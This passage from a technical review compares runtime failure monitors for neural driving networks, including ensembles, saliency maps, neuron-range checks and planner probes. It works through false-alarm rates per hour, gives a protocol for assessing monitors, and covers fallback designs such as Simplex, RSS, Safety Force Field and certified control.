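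Ten-member ensembles thus caught 96% of the failures in one study and about a quarter in the other. For the faulty networks, the gap probably comes from how the ensembles were trained. Ayerdi and colleagues gave each faulty network an ensemble of ten copies trained with the same fault, for example on the same kind of wrong labels. Grewal and colleagues describe only members that could drive several laps without failing. Their healthy ensemble was apparently processing images from a car steered by a faulty network, and its members disagreed once the car had strayed into an unusual position. Such an ensemble detects the consequences of a fault. Ten copies with a shared fault tend to agree, just as the common error b cancels out of the variance. A carmaker's ensemble would share the fault if it lay in the training data.

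This does not explain the weather failures. The strict threshold in the MarMot study accounts for part of the gap, but probably not all. On a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the ensemble scored a weather failure higher than a stretch of nominal driving 73% of the time, compared with 90% for SelfOracle. For the faulty networks, the ensemble's figure was 42%, worse than chance. SelfOracle's recall on those networks was higher here (79%) than in the later study (57%), possibly because the more lenient scoring here counted an alarm however early it came.

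Ayerdi and colleagues also drove a small rover at 0.4 metres per second round two indoor circuits marked with coloured tape. The mirror check caught every failure of the faulty networks and between 35% and 65% of those caused by corrupted images or physical changes such as covered lines and obstacles. The autoencoder that had done best on DAVE-2 caught none of the faulty networks' failures on the rover and about 10% of the others, so a monitor that does well on one vehicle may do poorly on another.

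The drawback was that the mirror check tended to raise alarms over harmless disturbances. On one circuit, it raised an alarm on 53% of the laps that mildly faulty networks completed without leaving the track. It was fast enough, though, to keep up with the rover's ten images per second, while the ensemble was slightly too slow and dropout took 0.175 seconds per image.

Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, trained a separate network to score how well a steering command fits the camera image. The monitor tries a range of commands, finds the one with the best score and measures how far the actual command is from it. A companion monitor predicts the next image for each possible command and checks which prediction is closest to what the camera records. This could reveal a slippery road. The researchers show a few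 examples from an indoor vehicle, such as a late right turn into a wall, but give no detection rates.

### Maps of what moves the steering

Bojarski and colleagues developed their maps of influential image regions to explain PilotNet. The calculation was fast enough to run on the test car's computer, and a screen in the car displayed the result. On one drive, the map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that the team believed was not in the training data. A passenger could watch such a display for signs of trouble, but a runtime monitor requires a numerical measure.

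Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from saliency maps. They trained a copy of PilotNet on 54,000 images from one front camera and used NVIDIA's method to make a saliency map for each image. The second network had the same layers as PilotNet but took the map as its input. To give it enough errors to learn from, they made the training maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet.

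A predicted steering-wheel error above five degrees counted as unsafe. For steering angles up to 30 degrees, the network caught 42% of the unsafe cases when given the maps and 18% when given the camera images. The rates were 56% and 51% between 30 and 60 degrees, and both were 68% between 60 and 90 degrees. The maps helped most on gentle curves, where a car spends most of its time. However, the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate, which is needed to judge these results because a monitor that flagged every image would catch all the unsafe cases.

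In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) assume that an unusual attention map goes with unexpected driving conditions. They convert each map into a score, for instance by averaging its pixels or measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. The monitor learns which scores are normal from nominal driving, so it needs no examples of errors. They report that it predicted 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds ahead.

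In the 2024 comparison, ThirdEye's recall was 88%, but only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. The low precision is partly due to the threshold, which Grewal and colleagues set for a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 0.1% for the ensembles. However, ThirdEye also scored best at the 5% setting. They had adapted the time windows to each recording's frame rate, which they say changed the results for both ThirdEye and SelfOracle. On the faulty networks, ThirdEye caught 95% of the failures, far more than SelfOracle.

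Computing the maps made ThirdEye by far the slowest monitor in the comparison. The time needed depends on the type of map, since NVIDIA's method mostly combines values the network has already calculated. A more basic weakness is that a map shows which parts of the image the network responds to, but not whether the response is correct. A network that learned from wrong labels to steer left at a junction may still respond to the correct lane markings.

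### Neuron values outside their usual range

The simplest way to use a network's internal values is to record them on the training images and later look for values that were not recorded. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) did this for classifiers. After training, engineers run the network on its training images and store which neurons near the output are on or off for each correctly classified image. On the road, the monitor raises a warning when it sees a pattern that was not stored. In the paper's example, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern matches none of the stored ones. To avoid warnings about trivial differences, the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in only a few neurons.

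This method doesn't depend on labels, so it also works for steering. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a simpler version that stores each neuron's lowest and highest values. If a neuron stayed between 0.2 and 3.1 on all the training images, a value of 3.4 triggers a warning. The monitor stores two numbers and makes two comparisons per neuron, and it doesn't require an extra run of the network.

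A monitor that only checks whether each neuron's value is within its range can miss unusual combinations. Suppose neuron A responds to a left bend and neuron B to a right bend, and no training image activates both. An image that activates both would pass the range check because each neuron stays within its own range. A monitor that stores on-off patterns would flag it. Cheng also proposes storing which of four intervals each neuron's value falls into, which captures combinations in more detail.

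On a laboratory race track, small changes in daylight set off false alarms. Cheng addressed this with a method from formal proof. For each training image, an algorithm bounds the values that every neuron could take if the image, or the output of an early layer, changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. The monitor stores these wider ranges, so it never raises a warning for an input within Δ of a training example. In the earlier example, if light changes could have pushed the neuron to 3.5, a value of 3.4 no longer triggers a warning.

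For a network that planned waypoints for a vehicle on this track, the wider ranges cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. If these are shares of images, the monitor would still raise a false alarm about every 27 seconds at 30 frames per second, compared with every 5 seconds before. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, but gives no figures. Some of the monitors that never raised a false alarm raised almost no alarms of any kind.

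The guarantee also holds in only one direction, because an image unlike anything in the training data may still leave every neuron within its range. The ranges come from the network's own responses to its training images, so a fault learned from those images counts as normal.

### Probes inside current planners

The internal values of planners such as UniAD and VAD have more definite roles than DAVE-2's. For each road user they detect, these planners compute a list of numbers, called a token, and use it to predict where that road user will go. They use another token to produce the car's own path. A probe is a small network that learns to predict failures from such values, without changing the planner.

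Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a probe called RiskMonitor for UniAD, VAD and two similar planners, GenAD and SparseDrive, in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They ran each planner on the nuScenes training scenes and marked every plan that would bring the car within one metre of another road user's actual position. The probe learns to weigh the road users' tokens by their relevance to the planned path, and outputs the probability of such a conflict. A second version also receives the planner's predicted paths for the other road users, relative to the car's own plan.

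The researchers compared the probes with a hand-written rule that checks whether the plan overlaps any predicted path. For UniAD and VAD they also trained ensembles of five planners, whose members voted using the same rule. The table shows how often each monitor gave a conflicting plan a higher risk than the safe plan paired with it.

| Planner | Overlap rule | Ensemble of 5 with the rule | Probe on tokens | Probe on tokens and predicted paths |
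|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.6% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| VAD | 71.6% | 70.0% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| GenAD | 76.9% | Not tested | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| SparseDrive | 77.8% | Not tested | 87.6% | 90.8% |

Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the spread of the planned end points, reached only 64.0% on UniAD. The spread measures uncertainty about the path, not whether the path is dangerous. It can be large when the planner has two safe gaps in traffic to choose from, and small when the planned path leads into a car that the planner has misjudged.

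The simple rule did better than its column suggests, because its warnings were usually right when a predicted path overlapped the plan. At the threshold that caught half the conflicts, 73% of the rule's alarms for SparseDrive were correct, compared with 54% for the fuller probe, although the difference was not statistically significant. But the rule found no overlap in roughly half of all conflicts, so it could not rank those plans, whereas the probes still could.

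These scores are far from good enough for a usable alarm. With one false alarm every two minutes, the fuller probe caught between 34% and 54% of the conflict episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught between 71% and 84%. Xiong and colleagues note that the 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure the monitor's performance at one false alarm per hour, and they do not claim that it is ready for real cars.

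The probe also triggered the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages near-collisions in reconstructed nuScenes scenes. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with the probe and to 33.3% with the overlap rule. Every scenario there is dangerous, so needless braking did not count against the monitor.

A probe often misses conflicts with objects that the planner has not detected. Such objects were involved in between 11% and 21% of the conflicts, and the token-only probe caught fewer of these at the same false alarm rate. Access to internal values may also be less useful than it seems. Advani and colleagues trained a small network on the 512 numbers from which VAD plans its path, and it ranked large path errors correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they used only the car's motion, the command and the planned path.

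Other recent monitors combine several signals. Advani and colleagues describe two, Redoubt and Argus. Redoubt checks for both unfamiliar internal values and uncertainty in the output. Argus checks the planned paths and intervenes when it detects a hazard. According to Xiong and colleagues, Redoubt assumes the true positions of objects and lanes are available, which an end-to-end planner cannot guarantee.

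Running a probe alongside the planner takes little extra computation. Most of the effort goes into collecting labelled failures to train the probe. Engineers would also have to retrain the probe for each new version of the planner, because retraining the planner can change what its activations represent.

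## Working out whether a monitor is good enough

Researchers usually report the share of recorded windows or frames that a monitor judged correctly. That share doesn't show how many alarms a driver would get per hour, and failures are much rarer on the road than in the test data. A simple calculation that accounts for both makes most published results look much worse.

### From windows to alarms per hour

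An hour contains 1,200 windows of three seconds. At its looser threshold, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised a false alarm in 4.6% of nominal windows, which gives

1,200 × 0.046 ≈ 55 false alarms an hour

At the stricter threshold, SelfOracle's false alarm rate was 0.2%, or about 2.4 false alarms an hour. The hourly number depends as much on the length of the window as on the percentage. Grewal and colleagues used one-second windows and set their ensembles' thresholds for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. An ensemble that met this target exactly would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, more than SelfOracle at 0.2%.

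These figures apply to weather like that in the training data. In rain, fog, snow or darkness, SelfOracle's alarm was on much more than the published rates suggest. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues counted only the start of each run of false alarms, reasoning that further alarms make no difference once the car is responding. Results on the altered tracks include 16,242 safe windows for a version of the monitor that raised no alarms, but only 8,649 for the variational autoencoder at the looser threshold. If the omitted repeats explain the whole difference, the autoencoder's alarm was on for 53% of the safe driving at that threshold, where the published false alarm rate was 12%, and for 31% at the stricter threshold.

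### When failures are rare

Suppose a network fails once in five hours. At 100 km/h that is one failure in 500 km, the average that NVIDIA's team gave for its best highway network in 2020. Five hours contain 6,000 windows, so a 0.2% rate produces 12 false alarms for every failure. The monitor predicts 56% of failures at this threshold, and the share of its alarms that are right is

0.56 / (0.56 + 12) ≈ 4%

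At the looser threshold, about 0.3% of the alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right at 56% recall, the monitor could raise only one false alarm about every nine hours. In the SelfOracle experiment, 32% of the alarms at the stricter threshold were right, but the simulated cars crashed or left the road 765 times in less than 20 hours of driving.

The calculation assumes that the weather stays nominal, that the monitor catches real failures as often as simulated ones, and that the windows are independent. Independence doesn't affect the average of 2.4 false alarms an hour, but it does affect how they are spread out. If the windows were independent, about 9% of hours would pass without a false alarm. In practice, low sun can cause false alarms in many windows in a row, so more hours would have none and a few would have many. The 0.2% is also a rough estimate, because the nominal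 recordings contain only about 122,000 images, or some 4,000 windows, and so about eight false alarms. With so few, the true rate could be anything from one to five an hour.

A monitor whose alarms are 96% wrong may still be worth having if the response is mild enough. With 12 false alarms for every 0.56 correct ones, acting on the alarms pays only if a correct alarm saves more than about 21 times what a false one costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out a similar break-even point for simulated robot arms. On an alarm, the arm stops and starts its task again. If p is the share of attempts that fail, a perfect detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford a false alarm rate of

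p / (1 − p) × (cost of a failed attempt) / (extra cost of a needless restart)

This came to between 2.0% and 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, which looked for a lack of progress and had a target rate of 5%, gave a worse overall result than never intervening. Every failure in the study was a task that ran out of time. A car crash is far worse than a timeout, so a car could tolerate more false alarms per failure. The same calculation still applies once someone has put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is.

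### Unusual images and coming failures

Many monitors detect whether the input is unusual, but an assessor needs to know whether the car will fail. Ayerdi and colleagues recorded each happening without the other on their small rover. The rover still completed its laps under mild versions of 13 image corruptions, such as fog and noise. It left the track when a badly trained network was driving, although nobody had altered the images or the surroundings.

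Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a monitor's score separates failures from safe cases. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and two safe cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

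Ayerdi and colleagues calculated this by comparing corruptions that made the rover fail with milder ones that did not. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder scored 0.37 on one circuit and 0.64 on the other, so on the first circuit it tended to give the harmless images higher anomaly scores than the harmful ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should score monitors on how well they detect wrong outputs instead of unusual inputs. In one example, an image classifier labels 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and 80.4% of brightened ones. A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm for every brightened photograph and for no ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, only about 20% of its alarms would coincide with a wrong label, and it would miss about a quarter of the wrong labels. It is also unclear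 how much brightening makes an image unusual, whereas a label is either right or wrong. A steering network's individual outputs can't be marked right or wrong in this way, so the tester has to let the network drive and record when the car fails.

Evidence that novelty predicts error is mixed. SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, but familiarity only weakly predicted accuracy in Keser and colleagues' tests on Indian roads. In September 2026 Advani and colleagues tested novelty scores based on the internal features of two networks. For LaneSegNet, the scores predicted large map errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. For the planner VAD they were almost useless, at 0.50 for features from the front camera and 0.53 for features from its bird's-eye view of the scene. VAD's test scenes came from the same collection as its training scenes, so few of them can have been very unusual. The result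 is therefore little guide to how the scores would perform in unusual conditions such as snowstorms, but it shows that a planner can make many errors on familiar-looking roads.

Some simulator benchmarks let researchers study the two properties separately. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each CARLA route that contains something new with a route at the same place, in equivalent traffic, without the new element. If the car fails on both, the novelty probably wasn't the cause. The CARNOVEL benchmark in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) puts cars on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that were absent from training, and scores how closely a network's uncertainty correlates with the car's infractions.

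### The 2026 audit of internal features

Advani and colleagues also tested whether access to a planner's internal values improves a monitor. They trained small networks to predict VAD's failures on nuScenes recordings and varied only the input. The first input was the 512 internal values from which VAD plans its path. The second was 24 values available outside the planner: the car's own state, the driving command and the six points of the planned path. The third combined all 536. The table gives the AUROC for each input under six definitions of failure.

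| Failure | Internal features | State, command and path | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the recorded one on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision the human driver avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m off to the side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |
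| Touching the road boundary when the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the internal features brought no improvement that could be distinguished from chance. The result for LaneSegNet was similar. Its internal features scored 0.780, its predicted lanes 0.825 and the two together 0.811. The 95% interval for the change from predicted lanes alone to both together ran from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.008, so a very small benefit remains possible.

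Whether the planner's internal values seemed necessary depended on which inputs they were compared with. For the failures in the table's second row, the internal features scored higher than the car's state with the command (0.753) and the planned path with the command (0.815), and only the full combination did better. Researchers who had tested just one of the weaker inputs would have concluded that the monitor needed access to the planner's internal values.

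Testing a monitor on the distance between the planned and recorded paths may be circular, because that distance depends directly on the planned path, which is one of the monitor's inputs. If VAD plans an implausibly fast path, the monitor can predict a large error from the path alone. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two failures in the table, which they labelled using the true positions of other road users and the map, neither of which the monitor received. The internal features still brought no resolved advantage. This answers most of the worry about circularity, though the planned path also helps determine these labels. All the monitors did noticeably worse on these two failures, which are closer to what an assessor cares about.

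Some of the high scores come from recognising the type of manoeuvre. The driving command alone predicted wrong headings with an AUROC of 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The average distance from the recorded path is also a doubtful measure of danger, because much of what counts as failure here is a difference in speed. After three seconds, 79% of VAD's paths were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, and only 32% were more than a metre to the side.

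The audit covers two networks and uses only recorded data, so none of its failures is a closed-loop crash. The monitors were also deliberately simple, and a more elaborate one might extract more information from the networks' internal values. The audit is still good evidence for trying inputs that are easier to obtain before seeking access to those values.

### Faults in the benchmarks

SelfOracle's long warning times may be partly due to simulated weather that worsened gradually. On the rover, corruptions began suddenly, and the vehicle left the track five to seven seconds later on average. When Ayerdi and colleagues required an alarm one or two seconds before the failure, every monitor did much worse on these cases. The requirement had less effect on the results for faulty networks, which drove for 20 to 40 seconds before failing.

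Much of this research also depends on one simulator, Udacity, and monitors can rank differently elsewhere. The convolutional autoencoder was SelfOracle's worst version in Udacity, but on the rover it beat the variational autoencoder, catching 17% and 27% of the failures from corrupted images on the two circuits, compared with 9% and 10%.

Another common fault is to choose the alarm threshold after seeing the test results. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SRP* by reporting results both ways. They ran three planners in closed loop on Bench2Drive and trained a probe on each planner's internal values for road users, the car and the map to predict collisions, traffic-signal violations and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. For the planner DriveTransformer, with thresholds chosen on the test routes, the probe caught 50% of failures. A simple baseline that measures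 how much recent plans and controls have changed caught 51%, but the probe warned slightly earlier. With thresholds fixed beforehand on other routes, the baseline caught 60% of failures and the probe only 44%, and the baseline had slightly fewer false alarms. The probe still gave slightly earlier warning of the failures it caught. On UniAD and VAD, the probe still did better than the baseline.

The same experiment shows that AUROC can overstate how useful a monitor is. The probe's AUROC on DriveTransformer was 0.833, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.261. That area is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over the possible levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how rare failures are. The test-route thresholds allowed false alarms in up to 5% of safe frames, or about three minutes in each hour of safe driving. When the probe caught a failure,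 it gave about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds' warning on average, depending on the planner. A car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time.

In most of these studies, an alarm has no effect on the car. Stocco, Grewal, Ayerdi, Liang and their colleagues all compared alarms with failures that happened anyway. Such a test cannot show whether a warning came early enough to help, or whether responding to a false alarm would have caused an accident. The robot-arm study suggests that this matters a great deal. Its monitors did well enough on measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was no better than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons that tested it.

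Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) did connect the alarm to the controls in *ARGUS*. Their monitor, Argus, projects the planned path and other road users' movements three seconds ahead, and hands control to a rule-based driver if it repeatedly finds a conflict. In closed-loop CARLA tests with UniAD, VAD and a third driving network, TCP, it prevented 64% of violations. This is more useful evidence than a detection score, although one of the two benchmarks gave Argus perfect information about its surroundings. Its takeover decisions had an F3 score of 0.899, so about half of them could have been unnecessary.

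Tests in which alarms stop the car also need scoring that doesn't reward needless stops. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that, across eight driving models, Bench2Drive's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A monitor that stopped the car for no reason could therefore raise the comfort score.

Physical tests are still small in scale. Ayerdi and colleagues used a slow indoor rover and scored the monitors afterwards on its recordings. Such tests can show that a monitor works only in a simulator, but they cannot establish a false alarm rate for a full-size car.

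### A protocol for judging a monitor

An assessor can avoid most of these problems by settling the following points in order.

1. **Define the failure, the response and the warning time.** A car travelling at 72 km/h and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes five seconds to stop. A monitor that warns 1.5 seconds ahead cannot support that response, whatever its recall.

2. **Fix the threshold on separate data.** Nobody should adjust it after seeing the test results. If the developers try several monitors or settings, they should report all of them.

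3. **Measure false alarms over many hours of ordinary driving.** The recordings should cover the whole operational design domain, including harmless rain and darkness. Report both the number of alarms per hour and the minutes for which the alarm is on. To support a claim of less than one false alarm in ten hours at 95% confidence, the monitor needs 30 hours without any.

4. **Test novelty and failure in every combination.** Include unusual scenes that the network handles well and familiar scenes in which a faulty network fails. Some changes should be sudden. Catching 20 failures out of 20 supports a recall of only about 86% at 95% confidence.

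5. **Compare the monitor with a cheap one.** Train the cheap monitor on the car's speed, the command and the planned path, then add the new signal and test whether the improvement exceeds chance. DAVE-2 plans no path, so its recent steering outputs can take that place.

6. **Recalculate precision for the failure rate expected in service.** If that rate is uncertain, do the sum for a plausible range, such as one failure in five hours and one in fifty.

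7. **Let the alarm control the car.** Drive the same closed-loop routes with and without the monitor, and count the failures it causes as well as those it prevents. Include routine routes, because a test made up of emergencies hides the cost of needless braking.

8. **Repeat the test elsewhere and after every change.** Use a second simulator and a physical vehicle. A retrained driving network may fail in different places, so its monitor needs testing again even if nobody has altered the monitor.

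## What the car does when a monitor objects

An alarm makes a car safer only if something better than the network can take over in time. This fallback may be a human driver, a simpler controller or a procedure that stops the car. Wang and colleagues kept their monitor, Argus, unchanged and varied only the fallback. On ten simulated routes with the planner UniAD, the car had 12.3 collisions per kilometre when the fallback was a basic car-following rule, and none when it was a rule-based driver that could also steer round obstacles and react to crossing traffic. Ten routes are a small sample, but the other two driving networks they tested showed the same pattern.

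### The Simplex arrangement

The standard way to combine an unproven controller with a trusted one is the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, compares it with the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs beside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The trusted controller gives up performance for stability and simplicity. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, it uses well-understood classical control and runs on a no-frills operating system.

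Engineers first define the safe states, for example every combination of position, heading and speed at which the car is in its lane and touching nothing. They then work out the recovery region, which is the smaller set of safe states from which the simple controller can always keep the car safe. The network drives while the car is inside the recovery region, and the simple controller takes over at its boundary. Taking over at the boundary of the safe states would be too late. A car heading towards a wall five metres away at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

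For lane keeping, the boundary depends on how fast the car is drifting as well as on where it is. Suppose the car has m metres left before its wheels reach the line and is moving towards the line at u metres per second. If the switch takes t seconds and the simple controller can then push the car back with a sideways acceleration a, it can recover as long as

m ≥ u × t + u² / (2a)

With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 2 metres per second squared, a drift of 0.3 metres per second requires 17 centimetres of room, and a drift of 1 metre per second requires 75 centimetres, nearly all the room a centred car has in the lane from the earlier examples. At 30 metres per second, a heading error of only 1.9 degrees produces the larger drift.

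An anomaly monitor such as SelfOracle measures neither quantity, so its alarms may not coincide with the boundary of the recovery region. DAVE-2 doesn't provide these quantities either, so a Simplex design for it needs a separate system to locate the lane and depends on that system being right.

### A time budget at 30 metres per second

Grewal and colleagues tested warnings up to three seconds ahead. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 90 metres in that time. The table is for a stationary lorry 90 metres away and a fallback that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. The detection delay is the average for Cai and Koutsoukos's faster monitor, and the switching time is an assumption.

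| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 0.66 s | 20 m |
| Switching controllers and building up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 5.9 s | 101 m |

If the three seconds start at the alarm, detection is already over, so the car needs 81 metres for the remaining steps and stops nine metres short of the lorry. If they start with the first unusual image, the car needs 101 metres and hits the lorry at about 41 km/h. A monitor's published lead time is therefore hard to use unless its makers say when it starts.

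For any speed v, braking rate b and delay t between alarm and braking, the car stops in time if the lead time is at least

t + v / (2b)

At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the second term is 2.5 seconds, so a three-second warning leaves half a second for everything else. At 30 miles per hour, the speed in many Udacity experiments, the term is only 1.1 seconds. A three-second warning can therefore be ample in the simulator but barely enough on a motorway. Rain makes an alarm more likely and also lengthens the response. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, the term at motorway speed rises to 3.75 seconds, and a three-second warning is too short even with no delay.

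Steering back into the lane takes much less time than stopping. A controller that can accelerate the car sideways at 2 metres per second squared cancels a sideways drift of 1 metre per second in half a second. But it has to locate the lane, possibly in the same snow or glare that impaired the network.

Stopping also has risks, because a car standing still in a motorway lane is an obstacle. At its stricter threshold, SelfOracle would stop the car for no reason about 2.4 times an hour. The car can instead slow down first. Slowing from 30 to 20 metres per second reduces the braking term from 2.5 to 1.7 seconds, so the car needs less warning to stop if the alarm turns out to be right.

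### Handing over to a person

The simplest fallback is to return control to the driver. In a Level 2 system, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises throughout. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* requires such a system to detect a failure and return control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, where the car drives without constant supervision, the system must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop.

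With a three-second warning at 30 metres per second, the driver would have half a second to notice the alarm, find the hazard and start braking. People in driving simulators often need several seconds to take back control, and longer if they were doing something else. A driver who needs five seconds would need the alarm 7.5 seconds ahead, when the hazard is 225 metres away.

Drivers' attention fades when they have nothing to do, though a driver who is watching the road should not need an alarm. Chow and colleagues consider handing over to a human problematic because of this lapse in attention. Improving the network makes the problem worse because the driver has less to correct. With NVIDIA's best highway network of 2020, a driver would have had nothing to correct for hours at a time. The trained safety drivers who supervised it on test drives are a poor guide to what ordinary owners will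 do.

US investigations of Tesla's supervised systems concern both the driver's attention and whether the car detects conditions beyond its limits. In April 2024 the road-safety regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot that had found many crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to react. In October 2024 it opened another into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), partly to find out whether the system detects and responds to poor visibility in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. If the system doesn't detect poor visibility, it can't warn the driver, who has to notice the problem unaided.

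### Checking the command instead of the image

Another kind of monitor checks whether the proposed command or path is safe, regardless of how familiar the image is. It needs rules for what counts as safe and information about the car's surroundings.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of such rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, which published it in 2017. The rules assign each road user duties such that no collision occurs if everyone fulfils them. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car responds after ρ seconds, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The minimum distance is

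vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum safe distance is 39 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 50 metres. The guarantee therefore depends on correct assumptions about how hard other cars can brake.

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field covers steering and braking together. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while holding its course, and assumes a limit on how hard the car can brake. The car's claimed set is the region of space and time it may occupy before it comes to rest, if it brakes at least as hard as the procedure requires and no harder than the limit. Two cars approaching each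 other at 20 metres per second, each able to stop in 40 metres, have claimed sets that touch when the cars are 80 metres apart. At that moment both must start their safety procedures or do something at least as good. If one car is following another, only the follower has to brake.

The check fits DAVE-2's output quite well. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample* tests a chosen steering angle and acceleration against a list of obstacles and corrects them if they are unsafe. Ng explains in *DRIVE Labs* that the correction changes the original command as little as possible while being at least as safe as the safety procedure. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* dismisses the idea as an imitation of RSS.

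Ng says the system provably prevents collisions if all road users comply and the car's perception and controls stay within their design margins. The condition on perception is demanding. Nistér and colleagues allow for imprecise measurements by assuming the worst value within a confidence interval, and for hidden road users by assuming someone may be behind a parked car. For outright errors, such as a missed cyclist, they run the check on three or more separate perception systems and follow the majority, so the car can still hit the cyclist if two of three systems miss them.

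| Monitor | What it needs to perceive | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly monitor | Only the camera image | A dangerous command on a familiar-looking road |
| RSS | Positions and speeds of other road users, and the lanes | Anyone the car's perception has missed |
| Safety Force Field | Shapes, positions and motion of all obstacles | Anyone most of its perception systems have missed |
| Certified control with lidar | Distances to points ahead, measured by laser | Objects that fit between the laser points |

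Suppose a driving network mistakes a white lorry for bright sky, and the checker gets its list of obstacles from a perception network trained on the same recordings. If the second network misses the lorry too, the checker approves the command and the car crashes, even though the checker's rules and arithmetic are correct.

### Making the controller prove its case

Chow and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitor cannot meet all three of its requirements, which are to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. Radar-based automatic emergency braking may brake too late to prevent a collision. RSS can be accurate and effective, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

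In a design called certified control, the main controller has to supply evidence, called a certificate, with every action it proposes. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. Checking the evidence is much easier than finding it, which may take complicated software. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can select measurements but cannot invent them.

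Snowflakes reflect laser pulses, so a simple monitor that used all the lidar points would either stop the car for snow or be so tolerant that it missed a motorcycle. With certified control, the main controller removes the points it considers snow and submits the rest to the monitor, which checks only that they lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the lane densely enough. With one setting, gaps between points may be up to 3.5 centimetres at a distance of 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance the researchers use for 70 miles per hour. Gaps of 90 centimetres would rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle.

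The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when only confetti was in the way. When they made the controller discard the points on the cables, the remaining points left a gap and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 82 lines of code and the controller has 2,231. *Certified Control* (2021), a later version, adds formal verification of the lidar certificate.

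A camera certificate is weaker evidence. The controller submits an image and the lane lines it found in it, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recordings from openpilot, the driver-assistance network, the monitor caught several errors but also rejected lanes with faded markings or with lines hidden by other cars. It rejected a false lane in a dashcam image from a Tesla that almost hit a concrete barrier, apparently because the car's software mistook a reflection for a lane line. A more plausible reflection could pass these checks, so an extended certificate adds lidar points to confirm that each line lies on the ground.

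DAVE-2 could not produce such a certificate, because it does not detect lane lines and has no lidar. Engineers would have to add a lane detector just to justify the steering, then show that the steering follows the certified lane.

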